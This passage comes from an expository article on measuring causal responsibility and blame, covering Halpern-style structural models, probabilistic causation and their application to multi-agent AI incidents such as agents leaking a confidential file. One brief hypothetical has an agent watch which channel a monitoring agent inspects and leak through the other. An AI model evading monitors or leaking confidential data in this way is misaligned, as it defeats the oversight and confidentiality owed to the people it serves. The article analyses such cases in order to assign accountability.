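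Blame can also be low when the harm depended on something unlikely. Chockler and Halpern borrow a case from Hart and Honoré in which one man drops a lighted cigarette near a forest and another deliberately pours oil on the dying flames. Hart and Honoré count only the second man as a cause. In a structural model, the first man is also a cause if the second would not have poured the oil without seeing the fire. But the first man's blame may be small, since few people who drop a cigarette expect someone else to pour oil on the fire.

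With an AI agent, someone first has to decide whose beliefs to use. If only people and organisations can be liable, the natural candidates are the vendor and the company that deployed the agent. A vendor that never tested its agent for leaks would be much like the doctor who did not measure the patient's blood pressure.

### The insecticide case

Chockler and Halpern apply the idea to compensation in an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300 in discomfort and lost work. The neighbour then catches a cold. How much should Joe pay?

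Their model has a variable C for contact with someone who has a cold, S for living near a sprayed field, CC for catching a cold, and I for immunity. If there is no contact, there is no cold. If there is contact, the outcome depends on which of three groups the neighbour belongs to:

| Immunity | Share of people | Cold without spraying | Cold with spraying |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 0 | 20% | yes | yes |
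| I = 1 | 10% | no | yes |
| I = 2 | 70% | no | no |

The shares reproduce Shafer's percentages if we assume contact. Spraying raises the neighbour's expected loss from $60 (20% of $300) to $90 (30% of $300), a cost of $30 before anyone knows whether the neighbour will fall ill.

Shafer points out that the law does not let anyone sue until there has been damage. Once the neighbour has a cold, I = 2 is no longer possible. I = 0 was twice as likely as I = 1, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. The spraying scores 1 if I = 1, because it made a difference, and 0 if I = 0, because the neighbour would have caught the cold anyway. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, and Chockler and Halpern put the damages at $100.

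In both the preprint and the journal version, Chockler and Halpern reverse the two cases in their explanation, writing that the spraying is a cause when I = 0 and not when I = 1. If that were right, Joe's blame would be 2/3 and the damages $200. Their answer of 1/3 is correct for the model they describe.

The same formula gives the $30. Before the cold, the spraying would make only the 10% of people with I = 1 ill, so Joe's blame is 0.1, and 0.1 × $300 = $30. The two amounts are consistent. If Joe had a hundred such neighbours, about 30 would catch a cold, and paying each of them $100 would cost him $3,000, or $30 per neighbour.

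The model assumes that spraying never protects anyone from a cold. Without that assumption, 1/3 may be only a lower bound. A court would also not necessarily award a third of the loss for a one-in-three chance of causation.

### Averaging over the leaked file

In the leaked file example, agent A sends the file with probability 0.5 and agent B with probability 0.1. To find the blame for agent A's act, we make agent A send the file and keep agent B's probability at 0.1. With probability 0.9 agent B does not send it, and agent A scores 1. With probability 0.1 agent B sends it too, and agent A scores 1/2. The blame is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95. For agent B's act, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.75.

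To find each agent's expected responsibility, we treat both agents' acts as uncertain. An agent that doesn't send the file scores 0, so we multiply the probability that it sends the file by its blame for doing so. This gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 for agent A and 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 for agent B. The sum is 0.55, which is the probability of a leak, because the two scores add up to 1 in every run with a leak. If we know only that a leak occurred, we divide by 0.55 and get 0.864 for A and 0.136 for B.

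| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the act of sending | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Expected responsibility, all runs | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Expected responsibility, given a leak | 0.864 | 0.136 |
| Score in run 1 (both sent) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score in run 2 (only B sent) | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores higher than agent B on all three averages. Its blame for the act is less than 1.3 times agent B's, but its expected responsibility is more than 6 times agent B's. The gaps differ because blame for an act does not depend on how likely the agent was to commit it. If agents A and B send the file with probabilities a and b, the blame for agent A's act is 1 − b/2, which does not contain a. Agent A's blame for sending would still be 0.95 if it sent the file only once in a million runs. Its expected responsibility is a(1 − b/2), which falls in proportion to a. Whenever a is greater than b, agent A ranks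 higher by both measures.

The order can change in other structures. Suppose that each message contains half of a password, so that the loss occurs only if both agents send theirs. Each message now matters only if the other agent also sends one, so the blame is 0.1 for agent A's act and 0.5 for agent B's. Agent B is the more reliable agent, but it gets the higher blame because agent A is more likely to send its half. The expected responsibility is 0.05 for both agents. The total, 0.10, is twice the chance of a loss, so averaging the scores does not make them add up to that chance.

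Blame for an act would make a poor basis for payment. A vendor would get no credit for making its agent less likely to leak. Blame also falls as the other agent becomes more likely to leak. If agent A leaked the file every time, the blame for agent B's act would drop from 0.75 to 0.5, although agent B had not changed. And if agent B's vendor wrongly believed that agent A never leaked, the blame calculated from the vendor's beliefs would be 1.

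Expected responsibility does better as a forecast. Multiplied by the $100,000 loss, it gives $47,500 for agent A's vendor and $7,500 for agent B's, which add up to the expected loss of $55,000. It could also help an engineer decide which agent to fix first. Alechina and colleagues similarly suggest that after a team's joint plan fails, an organiser may prefer not to give new tasks to the agents with the most blame. A plan with two essential tasks fails if either agent omits its task, so it has the same structure as the leaked file case.

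After a leak, the averages matter only while the facts are incomplete. Suppose agent B's log shows that it sent the file, but agent A's log is missing, and the probability that A also sent it is 0.5. If both sent it, each scores 1/2. If only B did, B scores 1 and A scores 0. Expected responsibility is therefore 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A. If A's log turns up, it will show which of the two cases occurred, and those scores replace the averages. Halpern makes the same point about Suzy, whose blame equals her responsibility once she has seen what happened. So for someone with complete logs, the first view gives the same answer as the 2004 score, and the agents' probabilities no longer affect it.

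### Followers who might not obey

The two agents in the leaked file act independently, but Rosenberg and Glymour's obedient gang is a harder case because one person's act affects another's. They consider a version in which the leader's order makes a follower's shot only probable, and conclude that under Halpern's method the follower's probability of causing the death is zero, however likely the follower was to obey.

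We can check this with three variables: GS for the gang leader shooting, HS for the henchman shooting and ED for the enemy's death. Either shot is enough, so ED = max(GS, HS). The henchman shoots only on the leader's order, and obeys with probability p. The leader shoots. Under the 2015 definition there are two cases:

- With probability p the henchman obeys, so GS = HS = 1. As in the gang that always obeys, he is not part of a cause, because changing GS alone saves the victim.
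- With probability 1 − p the henchman disobeys, so GS = 1 and HS = 0. Not shooting did not cause the death, because the victim would also have died if the henchman had shot.

The henchman scores 0 in both cases and so averages 0 for every p, while the leader always scores 1. Rosenberg and Glymour are right about this model. They also try Halpern's rankings of normal and abnormal situations and find that these do not reliably fix the result.

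The henchman scores zero only if he would never have shot without an order. Suppose that with probability q he would have shot whatever the leader did. If he would have, removing the leader's shot would not save the victim, so the two shots together form the cause and each scores 1/2. The henchman's expected responsibility is therefore q/2, and his willingness to obey the order adds nothing to it.

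Under the original definition, an obedient henchman scores 1/2, because his shot would have been decisive if he had fired without the leader. If he obeys with probability p and never shoots unprompted, his expected responsibility is p/2.

The 2004 formula for blame gives the henchman 1/2 as well, even when we combine it with the 2015 definition of a cause. To work out his blame for shooting, we first set HS to 1, which replaces the equation that made him follow orders. He would then shoot even if the leader did not, so the two shots are once again a joint cause. Rosenberg and Glymour report that the henchman is blameless by Halpern's measure of blame. This is true of expected responsibility, which Alechina and colleagues use, but not of blame for an act as Chockler and Halpern defined it. A defender of the 2004 formula could say that it rightly treats the henchman as someone who could have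 refused. But it also scores him as though he had acted on his own initiative, which he did not.

Another reply is that the variable GS stands for two things the leader did, shooting and giving the order. Suppose we give the order its own variable, OR, so that the henchman's shot depends on OR and not on GS. Changing GS to 0 no longer saves the victim, because the leader still gives the order and the henchman still shoots. Changing both GS and HS saves him, but changing either alone does not, so the two shots together form a cause under the 2015 definition. The henchman then scores 1/2 whenever he obeys, and his expected responsibility is p/2, the same as under the original definition. If the leader and nine obedient henchmen all shot, each shot would score 1/10.

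This answers the charge that the 2015 definition must assign obedient killers no responsibility, but it invites another complaint. The henchman's score rises from 0 to 1/2 because the modeller replaced one variable with two, although the facts stayed the same. Halpern could reply, as he does elsewhere, that the dispute is about which model is right. There is a good case for the more detailed model here, because a leader can shoot or give an order without doing the other.

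The case is even stronger for AI agents. When an orchestrating agent sends a confidential file and also tells a sub-agent to send it, its log normally records two separate actions, either of which could have happened without the other. An obedient sub-agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the model keeps these actions separate and 0 if it merges them.

Suppose the sub-agent sends the file with probability 0.9 when told to and 0.1 when not, and assume that any random draw that makes it send the file unprompted would also make it send the file when told to. After an instruction, the sub-agent's expected responsibility is 0.1/2 = 0.05 in the merged model and 0.9/2 = 0.45 in the detailed one. This difference would not affect who pays if one company supplied both agents, but if the sub-agent came from another vendor, that vendor's share could depend almost entirely on how the investigator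 chose the variables.

The difficulty does not arise when the orchestrator only delegates. If it tells one sub-agent to send the file, the loss would not have happened without both the instruction and the sub-agent's message, so each scores 1. If it tells two sub-agents to send the file and both comply, the instruction scores 1 and each message scores 1/2. Obeying an instruction does not reduce a sub-agent's score to 0 in either case.

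## Applying the score to long sequences of random decisions

Each agent in the examples so far acted only once or twice. A real agent may take dozens of actions before anything goes wrong, and each action can depend on what that agent and others did earlier. Triantafyllou and colleagues extended the score to such sequences. They kept Halpern's treatment of chance but concluded that the definition of a cause and the formula for the score needed to change.

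### Turning a random process into equations

The analysis starts from a standard model of several agents acting over time on partial information, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, and each agent receives an observation that may reveal only part of it. The agent uses the observation to update its information state, everything it bases its decision on, and then draws an action from its policy. The current state and all the agents' actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. For a language-model agent, the information state is the text it reads before acting, which normally includes a record of its earlier actions.

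A process in this form yields only probabilities. To work out what would have happened in a particular run if one agent had acted differently, Triantafyllou and colleagues rewrite each random step as a deterministic function with a noise variable U:

State: Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U)  
Observation: Oₜ = g(Sₜ, U)  
Information state: Iₜ = g(Iₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, U)  
Action: Aₜ = g(Iₜ, U)

Every line has its own function g and its own noise, and each agent has its own information states and actions. A context fixes all the noise, so it produces exactly one run. To test an alternative action, we intervene on that action and keep the noise the same. Different functions can produce the same probabilities, so the experiments assume a particular kind, called Gumbel-Max.

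The agents' policies are equations in the model, so changing an early action can change later ones. If an agent had not sent a file at noon, it might have sent it at one o'clock.

### Scoring agents instead of events

Suppose a set of actions is a cause of the outcome under some contingency. Let k be the number of actions in the cause and the contingency together, and let m be the number of actions in the cause that belong to one agent. That agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k over all causes and contingencies, or 0 if none of its actions is part of a cause. If the agent has only one action in the cause, then m = 1 and the score is 1/k, as in Halpern's book. Triantafyllou and colleagues credit Alechina and colleagues with extending the score from events to agents.

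Scoring each action separately and scoring each agent give different results for the orchestrator that sends a confidential file and also tells an obedient sub-agent to send it. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the orchestrator's message, its instruction and the sub-agent's message each score 1/2. The orchestrator's two actions form a cause by themselves, since changing both would have prevented the loss. For that cause m = 2 and k = 2, so the orchestrator scores 1. The sub-agent's message is part of a cause only together with the orchestrator's own message, so the sub-agent scores 1/2.

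### The assassin with a second chance

An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water before dinner. The assassin's policy is to poison the water whenever it is not already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies.

Removing the first poisoning does not save the victim, because the assassin would then have used the second opportunity. Under the but-for test, the smallest set of actions that has to change therefore includes the assassin's actions at both opportunities, so the cause of death is poisoning the water and then not poisoning it. Triantafyllou and colleagues find it odd to count the assassin's later restraint as part of the cause. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, which gives a better answer, the first poisoning is a cause by itself, under the contingency that the assassin still does nothing at the second opportunity.

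The score, however, is now 1/2, because there is one action in the cause and one in the contingency. If the assassin's policy had been to poison the water at the first opportunity and never try again, the assassin would have done exactly the same things, but no contingency would be needed and the score would be 1.

The score falls further as the agent has more opportunities. Suppose an AI agent emails a confidential file on its first attempt, but would have tried again at nine later points if the file had not gone out. Its score is 1/10, while an agent that would have given up after one attempt scores 1. A vendor could therefore lower its agent's responsibility for a leak by making the agent more persistent.

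The 2004 rule does not have this flaw, because it does not count facts held at their actual values. The assassin actually left the water alone at the second opportunity, so the score is 1.

### The bodyguard who could not have helped

In the second example, a bodyguard suspects an attack and has one dose of antidote, which can go into the victim's water or wine. The assassin sees which drink the bodyguard chooses and poisons the other one. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. The bodyguard picks the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

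The bodyguard had no control over this outcome, since the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. But all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because moving the antidote to the wine saves the victim if we hold fixed that the poison went into the wine. The bodyguard then scores 1/2 and the assassin 1.

Halpern usually avoids such results by excluding abnormal contingencies. Given what the assassin wants, a world with the poison and the antidote in the same drink is less normal than the actual one. If such worlds are excluded, the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause of the death. But the victim survives only in those worlds, so the assassin no longer counts as a cause either, and the death has no cause.

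A similar case could arise when a monitoring agent can inspect only one of two channels, and another agent watches which one it inspects and leaks through the other. Under Halpern's definition, the monitor's vendor would share responsibility for a leak that the monitor could not have stopped.

### Repairing the definition and the score

Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that both problems arise because the definitions leave out why an agent acted as it did. They object to holding the poisoned wine fixed while moving the antidote, since the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water.

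Their definition starts with a but-for cause, a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set belongs to the cause if the agent's information state at that moment would have been the same in the changed world. Otherwise, it belongs to the contingency. In the first example, the set contains the assassin's behaviour at both opportunities. At the first, the assassin has the same information in both worlds, so the poisoning is the cause. At the second, the assassin would have found clean water instead of poisoned water, so that action belongs to the contingency. In the second example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim. Adding the bodyguard's action would make the set larger than necessary, so the bodyguard scores 0.

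The new definition clears the bodyguard, but the assassin with two opportunities still scores 1/2. That requires a change to the formula, which becomes a weighted average over every combination of a cause, a set of alternative actions and a contingency:

Σ b_c × (m_c / k_c) ÷ Σ b_c

Here c runs over the combinations, b_c is the weight of each, and m_c is the number of the agent's actions in the cause, as before. The total k_c now excludes the agent's own actions in the contingency. The assassin's later restraint no longer counts, so the score is 1 whether or not there was a backup plan. The average also accounts for how many causes an agent has a part in. Christel Baier and colleagues had criticised the original score for ignoring this.

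The orchestrator example shows why the new definition and the new formula should be used together. The orchestrator's information state includes a record of its own actions, so changing its first action changes the information it has when it takes the second. The new definition therefore moves the second action into the contingency. Under the old formula, m is then 1 and k is 2, so the orchestrator's score drops from 1 to 1/2, the same as the sub-agent's. The same thing happens to any agent that remembers its actions, because it can never have more than one action in a cause. The new formula restores the difference between the orchestrator and the sub-agent. The orchestrator scores 1 for the cause involving only its own actions and 1/2 for the one it shares with the sub-agent, which average to 3/4 if both causes have equal weight. The sub-agent scores 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4.

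These two scores add up to 1. With equal weights, the scores always add up to 1 when no cause needs a contingency, because the agents' values of m for any one cause add up to k. In the 6–5 vote each winning voter would score 1/6 instead of 1, and in the 11–0 vote each would score 1/11 instead of 1/6. These scores look more like shares, but unlike the 2004 scores, they don't distinguish two agents that each leak half of a password from two agents that each leak the whole file. Each agent scores 1/2 in both cases.

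The protection against backup plans also fails when the backup is a separate agent. Suppose one agent sends the file, and a second agent from the same vendor would have sent it if the first had not. The contingency includes the second agent's inaction, which still counts toward k because it is not the first agent's own, so the first agent scores 1/2. If the investigator treated the two as one agent, the score would be 1. A vendor could therefore lower the score by splitting its system in two, unless the investigator groups agents by the party accountable for them.

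### How much the choice of definition matters

Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a team version of the card game Goofspiel to see how often the definitions disagree. Each of four players starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In each round, the players turn up the top card of a shuffled prize deck and each play a card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The two agents under study followed fixed rules. One tried to match the prize, and the other played its highest card for large prizes and its lowest for small ones. Their two opponents chose partly at random. The outcome to explain was the agents' failure to win.

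The outcome of even a short game has many causes. In one five-round game, the prizes came up in descending order, all four players matched every prize, and the game ended 0–0. The search found 19 combinations of cause, alternative play and contingency. The first agent could have won the game for its team by changing only its opening card, so it scores 1 by the m/k formula. The second agent could also have won by changing its opening card, but only with one other play fixed, so it scores 1/2. But the second agent had three alternative openings that could have worked, while the first had only two. As the weighted averages included more of this information, most of the responsibility moved from the first agent to the second.

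The main experiment used 50 games for each N from 4 to 8, or 250 in all. With N = 6, the two agents took 12 actions in total. In most of those games, Halpern's 2015 definition counted at least two of the 12 actions as part of a cause even though the agent would have had different information in the changed world. The but-for definition counted at least three such actions. Most games had 13 or more causes under Halpern's definition, and at least four of those causes contained superfluous actions once the contingency was included, as in the bodyguard example.

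When these faults were corrected, the largest combined change in the two agents' scores in any game ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. The highest possible total is 200%, because each agent's score can change by at most 100%. The m/k formula was the most sensitive to the first fault and the least sensitive to the second, which changed its scores in only one of the 250 games.

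The experiment shows that the choice of definition can matter a great deal, but not which definition is right. A "fault" here is a violation of one of the two principles that Triantafyllou and colleagues drew from the poisoning examples, and someone who accepts Halpern's verdict on the bodyguard would not consider such a violation an error.

### The cost of an exact score

Finding the smallest contingency is difficult even when chance plays no part. Under the original definition, deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete if every variable has two possible values. A proposed contingency can be checked quickly, but known exact methods for finding one can take exponentially longer as the model grows. If variables can have more values, the problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking a proposed contingency can then be hard, because condition AC2(b) requires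 the outcome to persist however we reset the other variables on the path.

Computing the score takes only a few such checks. Its possible values are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a program can check whether the score is at least some middle value and keep halving the range. With 1,000 variables, about ten checks are enough. Chockler and Halpern proved that computing the score is as hard as any problem solvable with a logarithmic number of these checks. The degree of blame requires a set of checks for every situation the agent considers possible. These sets are independent, so a program can run them in parallel, but there may be a great many. Twenty independent coin tosses produce more than a million situations.

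The score is easier to compute for some structures. Alechina and colleagues showed that, under the 2015 definition, it can be computed in polynomial time for team plans in which every task depends on one fixed combination of earlier tasks. If there are alternative ways to prepare for a task, the problem is NP-complete. Both results require equations without negation, so that completing one more task can never make the plan fail. An agent that retries when an earlier attempt has not succeeded breaks this condition, as does the assassin who poisons whichever drink has no antidote.

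Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, looked for good approximations of the score with limited computation. Their program picks a time, an agent and an alternative action to make one change. It then either adds another change or stops and replays the run with the same noise. If the changes prevent the outcome, it skips all larger sets that contain them. The program adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many paths at random and returns more often to the promising ones. A path is promising if it gives an agent a high score or brings the losing team closer to winning.

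They tested it on the card games Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. In ten-round Euchre, the program found the exact scores in every trial within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion. The figures for ten-round Spades were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. In 13-round Goofspiel, where an exhaustive search was not feasible, the program reached the known minimum values of the scores in 96% of trials.

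All these searches ignored causes and contingencies with more than four actions in total. Triantafyllou and colleagues had justified this limit by arguing that larger sets describe worlds very different from the actual one and are hard to understand. But the limit can also remove all responsibility. In the 11–0 vote, every cause consists of six votes, so all eleven voters would score 0.

The results also depend on the investigator knowing the noise. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic withheld it, their program drew ten contexts compatible with the observed run, scored the agents in each, and averaged the scores, much as Halpern would. In more than 75% of trials, the averages were within 0.25 of the correct scores, a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 1. More computing power would not eliminate this error, because many different contexts can fit the same run and imply different scores.

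Replaying a card game takes very little compute, but replaying an AI agent's run requires calling the language model again. A run with 40 actions and five plausible alternatives to each has about 58 million possible sets of up to four changes. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), a later paper from Triantafyllou's group, addresses the separate question of how much of one action's effect passed through later agents' actions and how much passed through changes in the state.

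Others have worked on faster searches. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) give a method for finding every cause under the 2015 definition, which is needed to compute a weighted average over all causes. The method starts from the outcome not happening and works backwards through the equations to find which changes could have led there. It handled all 390 random test models, which had up to 15 variables, but ran out of memory at 16. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) describes an algorithm that also returns a smallest contingency for each cause of a network's prediction, which gives the score directly. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) treats the exact score as intractable for failures of physical systems under computer control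 and proposes to approximate it by sampling.

Larger models are manageable if their structure is convenient. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, modelled ten attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, using just over a hundred variables. Their program found the full set of causes in about 1.2 seconds by working back from the theft one layer of causes at a time. The method requires knowing which variables affect which. On small random models, the exact version of the search found all the causes every time, even after the researchers added false links. When they deleted up to one true link per variable, it succeeded on only 40% of the models. An investigator who is unsure whether one agent could influence another should therefore include the link.

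Reyd and colleagues also ran their search on models with random errors. Halpern fixes the noise for the whole run, but they drew new noise for each test and counted a change as preventing the theft if the theft then occurred in fewer than 65% of samples. This threshold suits a system that nearly always behaves as designed, but not the leaked file case, where the chance of a loss was only 0.55 to begin with. If an investigator redrew both agents' random numbers, the loss would occur in about 55% of samples, which is below the threshold, even with no change to either agent's behaviour.

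## The second view: let causes themselves be probabilistic

Halpern's method assumes that hidden noise determines what would have happened in every situation, including situations that never arose. Suppose a treatment works on some patients and fails on others, and a patient who did not receive it dies. In a deterministic model, she either would certainly have recovered with the treatment or certainly would not have, even if nobody knows which.

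In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) rejects this assumption. It may be true both that the patient might have recovered with treatment and that she might not have. This can hold even in a deterministic world, because such a world may not divide neatly into variables with stable equations between them. Beckers quotes the statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who argue that people never have enough information to predict the future exactly, so their predictions have to be probabilistic whether or not the universe is deterministic.

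These critics' argument is weaker for AI agents than for patients, because an agent's software actually draws a number u that determines each action. But u determines only what the agent did with the text it was given, and no such number determines how a customer would have answered a different message.

If nothing settles an outcome in advance, a cause may merely make it more likely. For example, bombarding an unstable atom with neutrons can raise the chance that it decays within the next minute. If the atom then decays, the bombardment may well have caused the decay, although the atom might have decayed anyway. Glynn, who now publishes as Luke Fenton-Glynn, lists I. J. Good, Hans Reichenbach, Patrick Suppes and David Lewis among those who have analysed causes as events that raise the probability of their effects.

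### A cause that made its effect less likely

*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn 2016) gives an example in which the simplest version of this idea fails. Two mafia bosses want Police Chief McCluskey dead. Don Corleone orders Sonny to shoot him at a parade, and Don Barzini gives Turk the same order. Sonny will have the first chance to shoot. He will take it with probability 0.9, but he is a poor shot, so if he fires he will kill McCluskey with probability 0.5. Turk will get a chance only if Sonny does not shoot, because McCluskey's people will rush McCluskey to safety after any shot. Turk would then shoot with probability 0.9, and his shot would kill with probability 0.9. In the event, Sonny shoots and kills McCluskey, and Turk arrives too late to fire.

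Corleone's order caused the death, but it also made the death less likely. The chance of McCluskey dying was

with Corleone's order: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531  
without it: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The order lowered the chance of death because Sonny would probably get in the way of a much better gunman. Barzini's order raised the chance from 0.45 to 0.531, since Turk might have stepped in if Sonny had not fired. But Barzini's order did not cause the death, because Turk never fired. Raising the probability of an effect is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for causing it. Philosophers call such cases probabilistic preemption.

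A company could be in Corleone's position if it replaced an AI agent that leaks files in 8% of jobs with one that leaks them in 4%, and the new agent then leaked a file. The replacement halved the risk, but it was also a cause of this leak. The company would have to pay under a rule that charged it for harm it caused, but not under a rule that charged it only for risk it added.

A believer in hidden noise could say that Sonny's aim depended on wind and nerves, and that chance only stands in for these unknown details. A second example, from Fenton-Glynn's *Probabilistic Actual Causation*, makes this reply harder. A bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, and one person puts some uranium-232 next to the counter. A second person has a larger and faster-decaying piece of thorium-228, and has decided to put it there only if the first person does not act. The uranium sets off the bomb, although putting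 it there lowered the chance of an explosion. Radioactive decay is a quantum process, and Fenton-Glynn takes its probabilities to be objective features of the world.

### Raising the probability under a contingency

Fenton-Glynn handles preemption as Halpern and Pearl did, by testing whether the cause makes a difference under a contingency. The test uses a probabilistic causal model, which has a set of variables, a probability distribution over their values, and a function called do that gives the new distribution after any intervention. P(φ | do(X = x)) is the probability of the outcome φ when an outside intervention sets X to x.

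The definition keeps the first of Halpern and Pearl's original conditions, that X = x and φ both happened. The other two become:

- PC2: For some split of the inside variables into Z and W, with X in Z, and some values x′ and w,
  - (a) P(φ | do(X = x, W = w)) > P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w));
  - (b) the left-hand side remains higher than P(φ | do(X = x′, W = w)) after we also set any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
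- PC3: X = x is minimal, so every part of it matters to these probabilities.

Condition (a) is met if the act raised the probability of the outcome when we hold the other routes fixed. Condition (b) is met if the process that began with the act actually ran to completion.

To test Corleone's order, we hold fixed that Barzini gave his order and that Turk did not shoot. McCluskey then dies with probability 0.45 if Corleone gives the order and about 0 if he does not, so (a) holds. Sonny did shoot, and adding that fact raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.5, so (b) also holds and Corleone's order is a cause.

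To test whether Barzini's order was a cause of the death, we suppose that Sonny did not shoot. The order then raises the chance of death from about 0 to 0.81, which satisfies (a). But Turk did not in fact shoot, and once we add that, the chance falls back to about 0, so condition (b) fails. No other contingency satisfies both conditions.

An act that raises the probability from 0 to 1 makes the difference for certain, so Fenton-Glynn can treat the deterministic case as a special case of the probabilistic one. The shorter paper also sets conditions on the models a person may use. For example, the probabilities must be the true chances, and a verdict that something was a cause must still hold when further suitable variables are added. An investigator who calls an agent's message a cause of a leak would have to withdraw the claim if a more detailed model showed that the message never arrived.

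Halpern's method gives the same result for Corleone. Once we fix the noise so that Sonny obeys and hits his target, McCluskey dies if Corleone gives the order. Without the order, McCluskey survives as long as we hold fixed that Turk did not shoot. Preemption is therefore a good argument against equating causes with events that raise probabilities, but not a reason to abandon hidden noise.

### Processes that fizzle out

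A backup plan can fail because another process interrupts it, as Sonny interrupted Turk. A random process can also stop by itself, which the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer calls fizzling. Suppose both bosses give their orders, but by chance neither Sonny nor Turk shoots, and McCluskey dies of an unrelated heart attack. Each order satisfies (a), because it raises the probability of death under a suitable contingency, but fails (b), because the gunman who received it does not fire. Fenton-Glynn's definition therefore correctly counts neither order as a cause.

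An earlier account has difficulty with such cases. Twardy and Korb (2011), in *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths*, extend Halpern and Pearl's approach with "soft" interventions. An ordinary intervention makes Turk shoot or stops him from shooting, whereas a soft one gives him a particular probability of shooting. They explain in the online supplement that a variable's "actual value" can then be a probability distribution.

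As Fenton-Glynn restates the account, an act that occurred is causally relevant to an outcome that also occurred if some contingency meets three conditions. First, changing the act under the contingency raises or lowers the outcome's probability. Second, with the act unchanged, moving from the actual facts to the contingency leaves that probability the same. Third, the probability also stays the same when a soft intervention gives the variables on the path the distribution they would have had after the act alone.

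These tests work for the original shooting, but Fenton-Glynn shows that they fail in both directions when a process fizzles:

- In the heart attack case, they count Corleone's order as relevant. The order gave Sonny a 0.9 chance of shooting, and the tests use this chance and ignore the fact that he did not shoot.
- Suppose instead that Sonny does not shoot, and Turk does and kills McCluskey. Barzini's order is clearly a cause, but the tests count it as irrelevant. With Sonny out of the way, Turk shoots with probability 0.9 and McCluskey dies with probability 0.81. Barzini's order alone, with Sonny still free to act, gives Turk only a 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 chance of shooting. Resetting Turk's chance to 0.09 lowers the probability of death to 0.081, so the third test fails.

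Twardy and Korb were analysing causal relevance, a broader notion that includes factors that made the outcome less likely. According to Fenton-Glynn, they also accept that a complete account needs a theory of causal processes. The criticism still matters for AI incidents, where the log often records what happened at each step. If an orchestrating agent gave a confidential file to a sub-agent that never opened it, the handover did not cause the leak, however likely the sub-agent was to leak the file. Soft interventions would make more sense for an investigator who had no log and knew only how the sub-agent usually behaved.

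### Equations with several permitted values

Beckers keeps the equations of a structural model but lets an equation permit more than one value. Suppose a patient will die without treatment and may or may not recover with it. Let X be 1 if she gets the treatment and Y be 1 if she recovers. Then:

Y = 0 if X = 0  
Y = 0 or 1 if X = 1

If the patient did not get the treatment, both "she might have recovered with it" and "she might have died anyway" are true.

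Suppose she did get the treatment and recovered. The equation alone still permits her to die after treatment, so someone might conclude that she might not have recovered if treated, even though she was treated and did recover. Beckers prevents this by requiring a variable to keep its actual value whenever its inputs are the same in the imagined situation as in the real one.

A related proposal by Fausto Barbero lacks this rule. If Alice flips a coin and it lands heads, Barbero's system does not imply that the coin would have landed heads if Alice had flipped it. Beckers replies that this confuses the flip that took place with a prediction about the next one.

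Reyd and colleagues' method redraws the noise for every test, which would cause a problem with the leaked file. The rule also avoids this problem. If agent B had not sent the file in run 2, agent A's inputs would have been the same, so agent A still would not have sent it and the loss would not have occurred. We can conclude this without knowing u. But if agent A had been reading agent B's messages, its inputs would have been different, and it might or might not have sent the file.

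In the probabilistic version, each equation gives a probability for every permitted value. A variable with unchanged inputs keeps its actual value with probability 1, and a variable with changed inputs gets a fresh draw. Suppose a patient recovers with probability p if treated and q if not. The probability that she would recover with the treatment and die without it is then p(1 − q). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, this is 0.45. In a model with hidden noise, p and q alone generally do not determine this probability.

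The single answer depends on a strong assumption, as the insecticide case shows. Chockler and Halpern assume that hidden immunity decides who falls ill, which puts the probability that the spraying made the difference at 1/3. If we assume instead that there is no hidden immunity, we can apply Beckers's rule and draw the neighbour's outcome afresh for the case without spraying. The neighbour then has a 0.8 chance of staying healthy, so the probability that the spraying made the difference is also 0.8.

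The answer would be 0.8 even if the insecticide had no effect and the chance of a cold were 0.2 either way, provided the modeller listed spraying among the inputs to the cold. Beckers allows a model to include inputs that do not change any probability. If the modeller left spraying out, the cold would keep its actual value and the answer would be 0. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to dispute whether spraying should be listed as an input. Beckers says that assuming a model has no hidden variables requires careful justification, and leaves weaker assumptions to future work.

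### When the outcome might have been different

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, uses these models to define actual causes. The definition starts with a weaker but-for test, in which an outcome depends on an act if it might not have occurred without the act. Suzy's throw in the bottle example still fails this test, since Billy's rock would certainly have broken the bottle. Beckers therefore calls an act a cause if the outcome depends on it in either the original model or a simplified version of that model.

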